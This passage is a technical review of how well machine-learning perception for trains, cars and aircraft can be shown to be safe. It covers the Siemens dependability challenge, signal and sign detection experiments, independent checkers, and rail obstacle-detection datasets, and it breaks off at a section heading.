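The organisers received 32 entries from 18 universities in 15 countries. The methods ranged from classical statistics to neural networks, and neither kind clearly did better. No team, including the winners, gave a theoretical argument that met the target. In more than half of the cases, the classifier did worse on the new points than its team had predicted. A classifier can avoid all dangerous errors by calling every point red, but then the train would never move. A few teams met the target in practice or came close, but some of them did so by calling an unacceptable number of green points red.

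The wrong predictions are more worrying than the missed target. An assessor can still use a sound limit of 1 in 100, for example by adding an independent check, but cannot use a false one. Even if every team had worked at 95% confidence and an entry failed when just one of its three limits was wrong, only about 14% of entries should have failed. Bad luck with the new points could explain some of the excess, but hardly all of it.

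Many of the predictions were ordinary confidence intervals, and the teams were often careless about the assumptions behind them, including independence. The organisers had drawn the points independently, but a team can still violate the assumption by using the same points to choose the best of several models and to estimate that model's error rate.

The rules also let teams choose their confidence level, and many chose one well above 95%, which made the target harder to reach. At 99.9% confidence, even 3,000 points without an error cannot support a limit below 2.3 in 1,000. Some teams may therefore have missed the target because they chose a higher confidence level, and their limits are hard to compare with those of other teams.

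### What 1,000 points can prove

By the rule of three, 1,000 test cases without an error support an error-rate limit no lower than 3 in 1,000. Teams also needed cases for training, and a team that kept 300 for testing could reach a limit of 1 in 100 at best. So nobody could have proved the target on the smallest data set from test results alone.

The larger sets left more points for testing. With 10,000 points, a team could hold back 3,000 and just meet the target if its classifier made no dangerous errors on them. With 50,000, it could hold back 15,000 and still meet the target with up to eight dangerous errors. A lack of data therefore does not fully explain failure on these sets, although the classifier still had to be accurate enough to pass.

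Suppose the assessor hides a red island in the green area, and 2 in 1,000 of all points fall on it. The chance that a data set of 1,000 points contains none from the island is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in seven. In that case, the classifier would probably colour the whole island green. Its rate of dangerous errors would be twice the target, and the team could not tell this from the data.

If the team has good reason to assume that the green region has no holes or dents, it can rule out the island. Any straight line between two green points then stays green all the way, so the team can stretch an imaginary rubber band around the known green points and have the classifier answer "green" only inside it. As long as the assumption holds and the labels are correct, this classifier can never mistake red for green, however few points it has. It does reduce availability. For a square green region with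 500 known points scattered evenly across it, the band leaves out about 3% of the region, so a train would stop needlessly at about 3% of green signals. A red point inside the band would disprove the assumption, but the assumption could still be false even if the team finds no such point.

Most entrants made little use of this kind of reasoning. Almost all avoided adding assumptions, even where the points looked evenly spread and a statistical test could have checked this. Some did not even use the promise that the colours would not overlap. It is unknown whether the real data sets allowed anything as convenient as the rubber band. Nobody had solved the problem, so the organisers kept the process that generated the data secret to let others try.

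### Three published entries

*Siemens Mobility's AI Dependability Assessment Challenge*, a summary of one entry, describes a neural network trained especially to avoid dangerous errors. When the network's certainty fell below a threshold, the system gave the safer answer. The team estimated the system's misclassification rates on the three data sets to be at most 15.23%, 8.63% and 5.45%, and called these limits "reliable (though not guaranteed)". Even the lowest limit is more than 50 times the target, although some of the errors it covers may be harmless.

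In *dependable classification*, Deutschmann and Timpl tried to prove a property of the network itself, called local robustness. They calculated how far its output could change if a point moved slightly. If the output cannot cross the boundary between the two answers, every point in that small neighbourhood is certain to get the same answer. The proof involves no sampling, but it shows only that the answer is constant, not whether it is correct, so a network that always answers "green" would pass the check everywhere.

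Wei Huang's entry combined robustness with information about the correct answers. It won €3,000 and the award for the most original approach, according to the University of Liverpool's *Computer Science PhD student scoops Siemens 'AI Dependability – Student Challenge' award* (2021). Zhao, Huang and colleagues published the method in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), using the competition as their worked example.

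They first measured the shortest distance between a red point and a green one, which was 0.004013. They then divided the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004, small enough that each should contain only one colour. From the density of the known points, they estimated how often future points would fall in each cell. Finally, they tested the classifier on random points in every cell and added up the results:

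error rate = sum over all cells of (chance that the next point falls in the cell × share of the cell that the classifier gets wrong)

The estimated total error rate was 0.489%, with an upper limit of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence. This is almost five times the target, although it counts both kinds of error. The same classifier had an error rate of 1.8% on ordinary test points, and Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that it is robust. But if the test points came from the same mix as future points, the test measured the quantity the method is meant to estimate, and an estimate almost four times lower needs another explanation.

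The empty cells may provide one. Where a cell had no known point, Zhao and colleagues took the classifier's own majority answer as the true colour. If the classifier gets such a cell completely wrong, the method records it as completely right. With a data set of 10,000 points, at least 52,500 of the 62,500 cells would be empty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is strong if the classifier fails badly across whole regions, and suggest paying people to label those regions.

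The upper limit also looks too low. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, and a standard deviation is the square root of the variance. With the published variance of 0.000004, the limit should be 0.88%. Leaving out the square root gives the published 0.490%, so either the calculation is wrong or the table lists standard deviations as variances. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the method, gives the same figures.

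Extending the method to images is difficult because each additional dimension multiplies the number of cells by 250. Three coordinates would already need 15.6 million cells, and even a small picture has hundreds of pixels. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the cells they expected to occur most often. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they estimated an error rate of 3.7%, against 2.4% in an ordinary test. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the estimate was 23% against 8.5%. The method gave higher figures here because small changes to a picture often changed the network's answer. At the reported 6.74 seconds per cell, testing the 23,000 cells for the photographs one after another would take about 43 hours, compared with 42 minutes for the whole square of the competition.

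Dong and colleagues tested a random selection of cells instead, and applied the method to pictures from a simulated underwater vehicle. They still had to assume a representative sample, which the competition guaranteed. But they point out that developers usually collect similar amounts of data for each category, because they want the model to do well on all of them and may not know how often each will come up.

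### From points to signals

The competition was too weak a test to justify keeping any type of trained model out of safety-related work, which Braband and Schäbe had said should follow from a failure. The entrants were students with eleven weeks to prepare their arguments, and they did not use some assumptions that would have helped them. The competition does show that ideal data and a simple task are not enough for a proof, so an open environment is not the only obstacle. A few classifiers performed about as well as the target required, but no team could show in advance that its classifier would.

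In one respect, the competition was harder than reading a real signal, because the points had no known physical origin and the teams had little to base an assumption on. Railway engineers could use their knowledge of a signal lamp to justify something like the rubber band. The organisers expected progress to come first in tasks with modest safety targets where such knowledge is available.

In another respect, the competition was much easier, because the teams were given the two coordinates. On a train, software has to extract them from an image with a great many pixels, and most of the perception happens in that step. If low sun washes out a red lamp, the resulting point may land among the green ones. The rubber-band classifier would then label the point green, even though it could not make a dangerous error under its assumptions.

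## Experiments on reading signals and signs outdoors

Software that processes images from a train's camera has to find a signal in the picture, read what it shows and work out whether it applies to this train. Railway engineers know a great deal about their signals in advance, which makes all three steps easier, but poor light, bad weather and clutter make them harder. Researchers have studied both effects on railway, road and airport signs, mostly with simulated or artificially altered pictures.

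### What engineers know in advance

Signals have few enough possible meanings that engineers can list and test each one, but software needs more than the colour of a light to read them. *FRSign* (2020), a collection of labelled pictures of French railway signals, has separate labels for stop (red), maintenance stop (purple), go (green), warning (steady yellow), blinking yellow, and a warning combined with a speed limit of 30 or 60. A white light allows a shunting movement on some types of signal panel and indicates a direction on others, so the software has to recognise the panel as well as the colour. It also has to compare successive frames, because a blinking light can look steady in one frame and unlit in another.

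They can also list which signals to expect where. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) does this to generate test scenes. Its worked example has four types of signal, only three of which can appear at any given position, and spaces them at random along the track. Real railways place signals to suit braking distances and sight lines, so tests for a particular line would do better to take the positions from its map. *Safety violations on signal (light) detection*, a test scenario from the European research project VALU3S, uses the fixed positions. A train travels the same route repeatedly in poor light and bad weather, and engineers compare the software's output with the correct answers for each journey to check for missed red lights.

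Much of what a detector learns in one country does not apply in another. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that most national networks have their own mix of signals, so each needs its own data. For road signs, a study from the chip maker Qualcomm, *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), tested a detector trained on signs from 14 European countries. Its average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1 for finding and outlining objects, was 0.55 on pictures from the same collection but 0.38 on Qualcomm's pictures from more than 60 countries. Training on Qualcomm's pictures raised the second score to 0.65. Some of the difference may come from the cameras or the labelling.

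A train can stop when its software fails to read a signal, but only if a map shows that a signal should be there. If a car has no such map and its software misses a stop sign, nothing in the output shows that anything is wrong. Even a map will not reveal every missed sign. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mention that map updates may arrive late, that a car may misjudge its own position, and that temporary stop signs appear at roadworks and on school buses.

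### What the open environment takes back

A signal's design is fixed, but its appearance varies between images. Low sun, fog and foliage can make signals and signs harder to recognise, snow can cover the symbol on a sign, and dirt can dull its colours. In darkness, lamps stand out, but unlit signs depend on the train's headlights to be visible. In towns, brake lights and road traffic lights can look like railway signals.

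*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) sets a demanding standard for a system in service, which should work whenever a human operator succeeds, including at night, in rain and when foliage partly covers the signal. The study's dataset has 1,395 pictures from 25 French railway lines. The researchers avoided successive frames to keep the pictures independent and included different light conditions, but they call the coverage far from exhaustive. Even if a model read all 1,395 pictures correctly, the rule of three would support an upper limit on its error rate of only about 1 in 465. The limit for each type of weather would be higher, because it would be based on fewer pictures.

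Other public collections have gaps too. *OSDaR23* (2023) names only a few with railway signals, including FRSign, the German collection GERALD, and RailSem19, which covers railway and tram scenes from 38 countries. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) describes two well-known road collections. BDD100K has 100,000 labelled pictures but relatively few in fog, while ACDC, a bad-weather collection, has no ready-made bounding boxes for traffic lights or signs.

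People who compile image collections sometimes remove the hardest pictures. One set of Indian road signs at night leaves out frames with severe glare or motion blur. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested its model on every frame of the original videos, which include dense traffic, rain and unlit rural roads. A vehicle in service can't skip bad frames, so an error rate measured on the cleaned pictures is likely to be too low.

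Software can also correctly read a signal meant for another track and act on it. *Railway Track Specific Traffic Signal Selection Using Deep Learning* (2017) describes lines where several tracks run side by side. Most signals stand to the left of their track, but the rightmost track has its signal on the right, and some signals stand on platforms. A single camera does not measure depth directly, so a distant signal for another track may seem to belong to the train's track. A map resolves this only if the train's position is known accurately enough to tell which track it is on.

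Lazar and colleagues tried two simple rules for the same problem on roads. The first treats a sign as relevant if it stands within 5 metres of the nearest lane. It found 89% of the relevant signs, but only 54% of the signs it selected were relevant. The second requires the sign to lie inside an area drawn around the lanes. It also found 89% of the relevant signs, and 64% of its selections were relevant. Both rules missed 11% of the relevant signs, far more than the 0.49% that the company's full system failed to detect at all.

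### Missed signs by light and weather

Lazar and colleagues divided more than 2,500 hours of driving with a camera and lidar into 221,068 sequences. The system missed 0.49% of signs overall, or about 1 in 200. It missed 0.67% by day, 0.36% at dusk or dawn and 0.17% at night. It missed 0.52% in clear weather, 0.44% in heavy rain, 0.27% in heavy snow and 0.72% in fog, although fog made up less than 1% of the sequences.

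Surprisingly, the system did better in darkness and snow. This may be partly because road signs have a coating that reflects headlight beams and laser pulses. But people labelled the signs that the system had to find, and they may overlook signs in the dark too. A sign that neither the person nor the system detects doesn't count as a miss. The system also missed far fewer signs in towns (0.32%) than on highways (1.16%), so if more of the night driving took place in towns, that alone would lower the miss rate at night.

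The result also depends on how the researchers count. They define the miss ratio as 1 − recall, yet the part of the system that follows signs from frame to frame had a recall of 0.74, which would mean it missed 26%. The miss ratio and the recall must therefore measure different things, perhaps whole signs and appearances in single frames. For a train, the useful figure would be the share of signals that the software reads correctly while there is still room to brake. A signal lamp produces its own light, so results for reflective signs may not apply to it.

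### Stop signs in combined conditions

Vassilev and colleagues took braking distance into account. They tested whether five widely used detectors recognised a stop sign while a car could still stop for it, using the formula

stopping distance = (s × r) / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between tyres and road. At 30 miles per hour, with a reaction time of one second, the distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt.

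In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approached the sign at 30 miles per hour. The detectors' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres away, and then stay there. The first set of tests varied cloud, rain, fog, the sun's direction and the sun's height, each at three levels, and combined them with four degrees of obstruction. This gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios brought harsher weather, more kinds of obstruction, and signs with altered colours and textures. The detectors coped well in many scenarios. Among the weather settings, fog and low light impaired them most. The failures that Vassilev and colleagues describe in detail include these:

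| Sign and conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence finally reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden by an ambulance, clear weather | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Partly hidden by an ambulance, heavy rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Partly hidden by an ambulance, cloud, rain and fog at night | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Partly hidden by a tree, very heavy rain and fog | 0.70 | 8 m |
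| Altered sign, clear weather | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, thick fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance alone defeated the detectors, and bad weather delayed recognition by only about another two metres. With the altered sign, fog and low sun made a much larger difference at the stopping distance. The effect of fog therefore depends on the state of the sign, and testing each condition separately would not have revealed it. Confidence also rose and fell during some approaches. With the ambulance on a rainy night, confidence climbed to 0.68 at 16.5 metres and dropped to 0.55 three metres later, where a car that had started to brake might release its brakes.

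These cases show which combinations cause trouble, but they are a selection, so they don't give an overall failure rate. CARLA simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur, and the detectors were trained on general photographs rather than driving scenes. Vassilev and colleagues also made the tests too lenient in one respect by using the dry-road stopping distance even in heavy rain.

The experiments also included two drives in a real car, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 miles per hour, average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was about 10 metres away, then recovered at 7 metres. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors still missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 metres. Because they all agreed, comparing their outputs would not have revealed the error.

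### Checking a sign against its specification

A sign's standard design allows another kind of check, which uses no trained model. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, built one for KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying AI for trains. It covers three signs used in shunting yards, where railways sort and assemble trains. Each sign shows two semicircles, and the signs differ only in the semicircles' angle, which is 0 degrees for "stop" and 45 or 90 degrees for the two signs that allow a train to pass.

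A trained detector finds a sign and reports its type and position. The checker then cuts that part out of the picture, converts it to greyscale and looks for outlines of a suitable size. It fits a line through each outline to measure its angle. It accepts the sign only if it finds two separate outlines with similar areas and similar angles, and the angle is within 18 degrees of the one specified for that type.

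Roßbach and Leuschel had too few real pictures for a large test, so they generated 28,283 pictures containing 43,638 signs. They altered a small number of sign images by mirroring, blurring, rescaling, brightening, darkening or adding noise, and pasted them into views from a driver's cab. Three versions of the detector produced 4,597, 3,545 and 5,944 false detections. With the checker, 2, 3 and 0 remained, or about 1 in 2,800 overall. The checker also rejected 10 to 15% of the correct detections, which lowered the share of signs found from 52–61% to 47–52%. Checking a sign took 0.7 milliseconds, less than detecting it.

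The low share of signs found raises concerns about the detector, whose largest version scored best on the original test pictures but found the fewest signs in the generated ones. The checker cannot catch missed signs because it examines only what the detector reports. Roßbach and Leuschel also did not consider which track a sign belongs to, so the checker would accept a genuine "proceed" sign meant for the next track. Their generated pictures had no added fog, snow or leaves, and because all 43,638 were copies of a few images, they represent far fewer independent cases.

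### The checker in a simulated yard

Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, tested what happens when the checker's decisions control a train. Their simulation repeatedly chose a real picture matching the train's position and the nearest signal's state, and passed it to the detector. An optional map-based rule ignored signals reported where the map showed none, and stopped the train if the detector found none where the map showed one. They ran 500 journeys for each combination of map and checker.

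Without the map or the checker, every journey was safe, but only because the detector falsely detected a stop signal almost immediately and the train halted. With the map alone, 82.8% of journeys had no dangerous situations. Adding the checker lowered this to 63.0%, even though the checker removed every false detection.

Gruteser and colleagues traced the problem to stop signals that the checker wrongly rejected. In some journeys, the detector correctly read a signal as "proceed" before the signal changed to "stop". The map rule no longer applied, so when the checker rejected the new reading, the train ran past the signal. When they exempted stop signals from the check, 80.4% of journeys were safe. The difference from 82.8% could be due to chance. A checker should therefore be able to reject a "proceed" reading but never a "stop" reading.

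The percentages do not predict accident rates in a real yard, because the distance at which signals became visible was arbitrary and signals and other equipment could change at a quarter of all steps in the simulation. Among the settings that let the train make progress, the map without the checker did best, but it still failed in about one journey in six. Gruteser and colleagues suspect that the detector's errors caused these failures, including missed signals that the map rule did not make up for.

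### One runway-sign network in three cockpit systems

A missed sign is less dangerous when a pilot is also looking for signs. Aviation accounts for this with design assurance levels (DAL), which run from D, for software whose failure has minor effects, to A, for the most critical software. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel designed three hypothetical systems around one neural network that finds airport signs. The first reads signs aloud to the pilot and needs DAL D. The second warns the pilot of a "do not enter" sign, brakes the aircraft if the pilot doesn't react, and needs DAL C. The third helps steer an aircraft that taxis by itself and needs DAL B or A.

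The network and its errors are the same in all three systems. Dmitriev and colleagues used 500 pictures from a flight simulator, keeping 30% for testing, and added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos to the test set. The network scored over 99% on the test set. They call this score precision, but their formula is the one for recall, so false detections do not lower it. They also counted it as a pass when the network reported no sign in poor visibility. That is reasonable when a pilot is reading the signs anyway, but in the third system a missed sign could let an aircraft cross onto an occupied runway. In any case, about 200 test pictures are too few to show that the error rate is below about 1.5%.

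In a follow-up paper, *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built the second system. They added another type of network, trained by a different person on pictures from a different simulator. A monitor blocks the output if the two networks disagree about the type of sign or if their estimates of its position are too far apart. They set the permitted distance so that the system would remain available more than 95% of the time.

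Of the 23 certification objectives they examined for DAL C, they met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network instead of the final program. For the other five, which include showing that tests have exercised the whole network, they relied on the second network and the monitor. This depends heavily on the two networks not making the same mistake, and the data provide little evidence of that in bad weather. One list of their pictures has 552 entries, of which 96 show fog and 48 show snow. Even if the networks never failed together on the 48 snowy pictures, they could still fail together in about 6% of snowy scenes.

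### What an independent check is worth

Suppose tests show that a signal reader reports "proceed" for fewer than 1 in 1,000 red signals, and that a checker accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those wrong reports. By the rule of three, each test requires 3,000 cases without an error, and engineers can create artificial wrong reports to test the checker. If the reader and the checker fail independently, the checker will accept a wrong "proceed" report for fewer than 1 in a million red signals. Showing the same error rate for the reader alone would require 3 million cases without an error.

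If 1 wrong report in 100 has a cause that also misleads the checker, the limit rises to about 11 in a million. One such cause is a "proceed" signal for the adjacent track. The KI-LOK checker also uses the same picture as the detector, so a reflection with the right shape could mislead both. Dirt on the lens, however, should usually make the checker reject a sign, which is safe if the sign means "proceed".

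A simple task helps assurance mainly because engineers can describe a correct answer, check the model's output against that description, and have the train stop if they don't match. A model can still be inaccurate on a simple task, as the KI-LOK detector was.

### Where stopping causes trouble

Even rare failures to read a signal can cause frequent delays on a busy line. If the software cannot read 1 signal in 200 and a train passes 100 signals on a journey, the train will make about one unnecessary stop every two journeys, and the trains behind it must wait. The operator would then have a strong reason to loosen the checker's tolerances, which would let more errors through.

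Stopping can also be dangerous. A train may stop in a smoke-filled tunnel or across a level crossing, and after a long wait passengers may force the doors and walk along the track. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for a sign that isn't there may be hit from behind. An aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the path of one that is landing, and braking late in a take-off may leave too little runway to stop on. The second system that Dmitriev and colleagues designed is active only during taxiing, and the pilot can override it.

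Railway engineers know in advance most of the places where a train should not stop, such as tunnels and road crossings. They could require a train to confirm its reading of the next signal before entering one, and to wait outside if it can't. This works only where the camera can see that signal from the waiting point or the train can receive the signal's state by data link.

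## Experiments on detecting obstacles and people

Railway engineers can decide in advance where a train should wait for a signal, but they cannot know where it will meet an obstacle. Obstacles include people, cars, fallen trees and misplaced drag shoes, the metal wedges that staff lay on a rail to stop wagons. They can also be above the track. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) cites German news reports of bicycles hanging from the overhead line.

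A detector therefore has to watch all the space the train is about to pass through. Tagiew describes this space as a tube that follows the track and has the outline of the structure gauge, the cross-section that must stay clear for a train to pass. Unlike a signal reader, the detector cannot resort to stopping the train whenever its output is uncertain.

### How far ahead a train has to see

A train cannot steer around an obstacle, so the detector has to find it while the train can still stop. The stopping distance is

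distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. Take a train at 100 kilometres per hour, or 27.8 metres per second, with an assumed reaction time of 2 seconds and an assumed braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared. It covers 56 metres before the brakes act and another 551 metres while braking, so it needs about 607 metres in all. *OSDaR23* puts the braking distances of trains at about five times those of road vehicles.

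Suppose the train's camera has 4,096 pixels across a 30-degree field of view. At 607 metres, the picture covers a width of 2 × 607 × tan 15° ≈ 325 metres, or 12.6 pixels per metre. A person half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall is then about 6 pixels wide and 21 pixels high.

A longer lens makes the person larger in the image but narrows the view. With a 12-degree lens, the person would be about 16 pixels wide and 55 high, but on a curve with a radius under about 3 kilometres, the track 607 metres ahead would be outside the image. For this reason, the vehicle that recorded OSDaR23 carried its cameras in sets of three, pointing left, ahead and right.

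RailGoerl24, the collection of staged scenes with amateur actors, was recorded with a single camera whose images are 1,920 pixels wide and span 85.7 degrees. A person 607 metres away would be about 1 pixel wide and 3 pixels high. A model can learn from these images what people on a track look like at close range, but not how to detect people in time at 100 kilometres per hour.

### What human drivers manage

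Human drivers often can't see far enough to stop in time either. Their performance matters because European rules allow developers to argue that a new system is safe by comparing it with an existing one. Tagiew collected the measurements he could find of how far away drivers notice objects. The distances are medians, meaning that drivers had noticed half of the objects by that point, and they don't show what share of obstacles drivers miss altogether. The last column of this table gives the highest speed from which a train could stop within each distance, calculated with the formula above.

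| Object | Median detection distance | Highest speed for stopping in time |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | 80 km/h |
| Car, by day | 300 m | 69 km/h |
| Person, by day | 240 m | 61 km/h |
| Any of these, at night | under 60 m | under 28 km/h |
| Tree | 60 m | 28 km/h |
| Fallen rock | 30 m | 19 km/h |

A train travelling at 100 kilometres per hour will still hit a person at 82 kilometres per hour if the driver notices them 240 metres away. At night, the train will barely have begun to slow down before it hits them. Matching a human driver is therefore a much easier target for a system than stopping in time, especially in the dark.

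The figures for trees and rocks come from Japanese accident statistics. These presumably leave out cases where the driver saw the obstacle early and stopped, so they may understate how well drivers detect obstacles. Detection distance also depends heavily on contrast. By day, drivers noticed a 0.4-square-metre object at more than 750 metres when its contrast with the background was 30%, but at only 240 metres when it was 8%.

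Detecting an obstacle too late to avoid a collision can still save lives. In one of Tagiew's examples, a train approaches a stranded car at 130 kilometres per hour and can brake without delay at 1 metre per second squared. It can avoid the collision if it detects the car from more than 652 metres away. He assumes that the car's driver can hear the train's horn from 350 metres at most. By his formula, a train that starts braking at that distance takes 11.5 seconds to reach the car, which may be long enough for the driver to get out. If it starts braking at 60 metres, it reaches the car in only 1.7 seconds.

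Tagiew therefore rejects a simple miss rate and asks at what distance a system will have detected a given percentage of obstacles. A target such as the 1% of missed obstacles in Zeller's project is clear only if it specifies a distance. Even the median detection distance can mislead, because detection distances vary less for computer vision than for people, so a driver and a detector with the same median may differ in how often they notice an obstacle very late.

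### What a false alarm costs

Tagiew considers avoiding false alarms harder than detecting obstacles early. Many main-line trains can't release their emergency brakes until they have come to a complete stop, so they have to stop even if a closer view shows that the "person" is a bush. An earlier German project, KOMPAS, suggested a limit of one unnecessary emergency stop in 10,000 hours. Tagiew proposes a limit of one false alarm in 100 hours for the horn, which delays nobody. A system could then sound the horn on weaker evidence than it would need to brake.

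A camera that takes 10 pictures a second takes 360 million in 10,000 hours, nearly all of them without an obstacle. If the detector wrongly reported an obstacle in one picture in a million, the train would make up to 360 false stops. The software can wait until the detector reports an obstacle in several pictures before it brakes, but a train at 100 kilometres per hour travels 28 metres in each second of waiting, and a bush that looks like a person in one picture is likely to look like one in the next.

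False alarms are at least easy to measure. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the KOMPAS limit takes 30,000 hours without a false stop. Railways can collect those hours on ordinary journeys, with a driver in charge and the detector disconnected from the brakes. Testing for misses took 3 million hours, a hundred times as long, in the earlier illustration, where a train met one obstacle in 10,000 hours. If obstacles were that rare, a detector that only just met the KOMPAS limit would make one false stop for every real obstacle.

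*Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) quotes a British union safety official who argues that closing a railway line raises the overall risk that day because people travel by car instead.

### What the rail collections contain

OSDaR23 consists of 45 short scenes recorded in Hamburg in September 2021. It has 204,091 labels, of which 73,421 mark people, but each label marks one object in one sensor's data at one moment, so a single passenger on a platform can account for hundreds of labels. The sensors recorded ten times a second, and the dataset contains only 1,534 time steps, or about two and a half minutes. Even if the scenes were independent and a detector made no mistakes in any of them, the rule of three would support an upper limit of only 1 in 15 on its error rate per scene.

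The collection covers a wider range of objects than most, with 3,288 labels for animals, 410 for flames, 188 for smoke and 79 for drag shoes. It has no classes for fallen trees, rocks or floods.

RailGoerl24 has only people and bicycles, but it shows them in dangerous positions that earlier public collections lack. Tagiew and colleagues left the actors' faces unblurred. Blurring protects privacy, but a model trained on blurred faces might learn to detect the blur instead of the person. All 298 bicycle labels come from two video sequences, one showing a bicycle standing on the track and the other a bicycle lying on the rails.

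*Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger benchmark of 2,500 pictures from OSDaR23, its successor OSDaR26, unpublished recordings and YouTube videos. The researchers chose the pictures by hand, favouring complex scenes such as stations, level crossings and workers on the track, and made sure that the test pictures showed different places from the training pictures. Choosing by hand adds variety, but the sample is not representative.

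Bad weather is the largest gap in these collections. In *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training*, a report for the European research programme Europe's Rail, Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues (2025) note a clear lack of data for heavy rain, dense fog and direct sun at sunrise or sunset. Neither they nor Bätz and colleagues give separate scores for each type of weather or light. Lazar and colleagues could do so for road signs because they had more than 2,500 hours of driving to divide up.

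### Scores on rail pictures

RAIL-BENCH tests detectors on seven classes: trains, people, road vehicles, bicycles, signals, signal poles and the poles that carry the overhead line. A detector must draw a box around each object. The box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the labelled one, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The benchmark reports average precision, the same kind of score as in the road-sign tests.

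The best of the five detector versions that Bätz and colleagues tested scored 0.40 on easy objects, 0.30 at the moderate level and 0.21 at the hard level. Easy objects cover at least 2,500 pixels and are less than 25% hidden. The moderate level includes objects as small as 900 pixels and up to 75% hidden, and the hard level includes all objects. The person in the distance example covers only about 130 pixels, so counts only at the hard level. With the same camera, that person would be large enough for the moderate level at about 235 metres and for the easy level at about 141 metres. A train could stop within those distances only from speeds of up to about 60 and 46 kilometres per hour, respectively.

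With a required overlap of 0.5, the same detector scored 0.71 for people, 0.48 for trains, 0.46 for road vehicles, 0.35 for signals and 0.15 for bicycles. Signals scored only half as well as people despite their standard design. The detector had to search the whole picture without a map, and signals facing the other way did not count even though they can look similar. The benchmark therefore leaves out much of what makes reading a signal simple. It also makes obstacle detection look less open-ended than it is, because none of the seven classes would cover a cow or a fallen tree.

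Average precision differs from a miss rate, and it can be too strict for distant objects. If the box around a person 6 pixels wide is off by 2 pixels sideways, its overlap with the correct box falls to 0.5. At any stricter threshold, the detection would count as both a miss and a false alarm. At 607 metres, those 2 pixels correspond to 16 centimetres, which would rarely affect the decision to brake. Tagiew makes a similar objection, and adds that average precision rates single pictures, whereas an obstacle appears in a long sequence of pictures taken from a train.

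Neumaier and colleagues tested whether training on one set of rail pictures helps on another. They started with a detector of a type published in 2015 that had learned from everyday photographs. They trained one copy further on OSDaR23 and another on RailGoerl24. On scenes held back from the same collection, each copy did much better than the original, and its score at a required overlap of 0.75 almost tripled. They then tried all three versions on new recordings from the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, with these average precisions:

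| | Original detector | Trained on OSDaR23 | Trained on RailGoerl24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 0.345 | 0.281 | 0.356 |
| People covering 1,024 to 9,216 pixels | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.174 |
| People covering fewer than 1,024 pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trains | 0 | 0.027 | not tested |

Most of the improvement disappeared on the new recordings, where the trains were mostly far away and in the dark, and looked very different from those in OSDaR23. A detector that scores 0.027 still misses most of the trains, although Neumaier and colleagues treat the rise from 0 to that score as proof that training on rail images works.

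The zeros for people who appear small matter more, because the person 607 metres away belongs in that group. Even at its lowest threshold, the version trained on RailGoerl24 found only about 70% of the labelled people. It therefore missed about 30%, far more than 1%, although this figure counts people in single pictures, not over whole approaches. A newer detector might do better, and Neumaier and colleagues wanted to test their training process more than to build the best possible model.

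### From cars to trains

Road perception has much more data and research behind it than rail perception. Tagiew reports about ten times as much research activity, so railways would save a great deal of work if they could adopt models built for cars.

The benchmarks give mixed evidence about how well such models transfer. On RAIL-BENCH, further training on rail pictures raised the best detector's score for people from 0.55 to 0.71, apparently because people on railways look different from people in everyday photographs. On the Deutsche Bahn recordings, training on OSDaR23 made detection of people worse. The results likely differ in part because Bätz and colleagues took their training and test pictures from the same sources, with similar cameras and the same labelling rules. The background also matters. Neumaier and colleagues suspect that their original detector missed bicycles on the rails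 because it had learned to associate them with roads or nearby people.

Hunter and colleagues asked eight British railway professionals about the same issue. All of them stressed that trains are not like cars. Two union safety officials explained that a car driver can react to signals as they appear, while a train driver has to know the positions of signals and level crossings kilometres in advance. Learning a new route takes weeks or months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. The participants had little wish to replace drivers but welcomed technology that helps them, particularly in reading signs and signals.

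Eight people recruited through a drivers' union are not a representative sample of the industry, and they have an interest in keeping drivers on trains. Their point about route knowledge is still sound, but it could also be an argument for automation, since software can store a route.

Some obstacles also call for measures outside the train. Hunter and colleagues discuss the derailment at Stonehaven in Scotland, where a train hit debris that had come down onto the track because of defective drainage. They think detecting the debris early enough would have been impractical, and the remedy was proper drainage.

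### How drivers judge what they see

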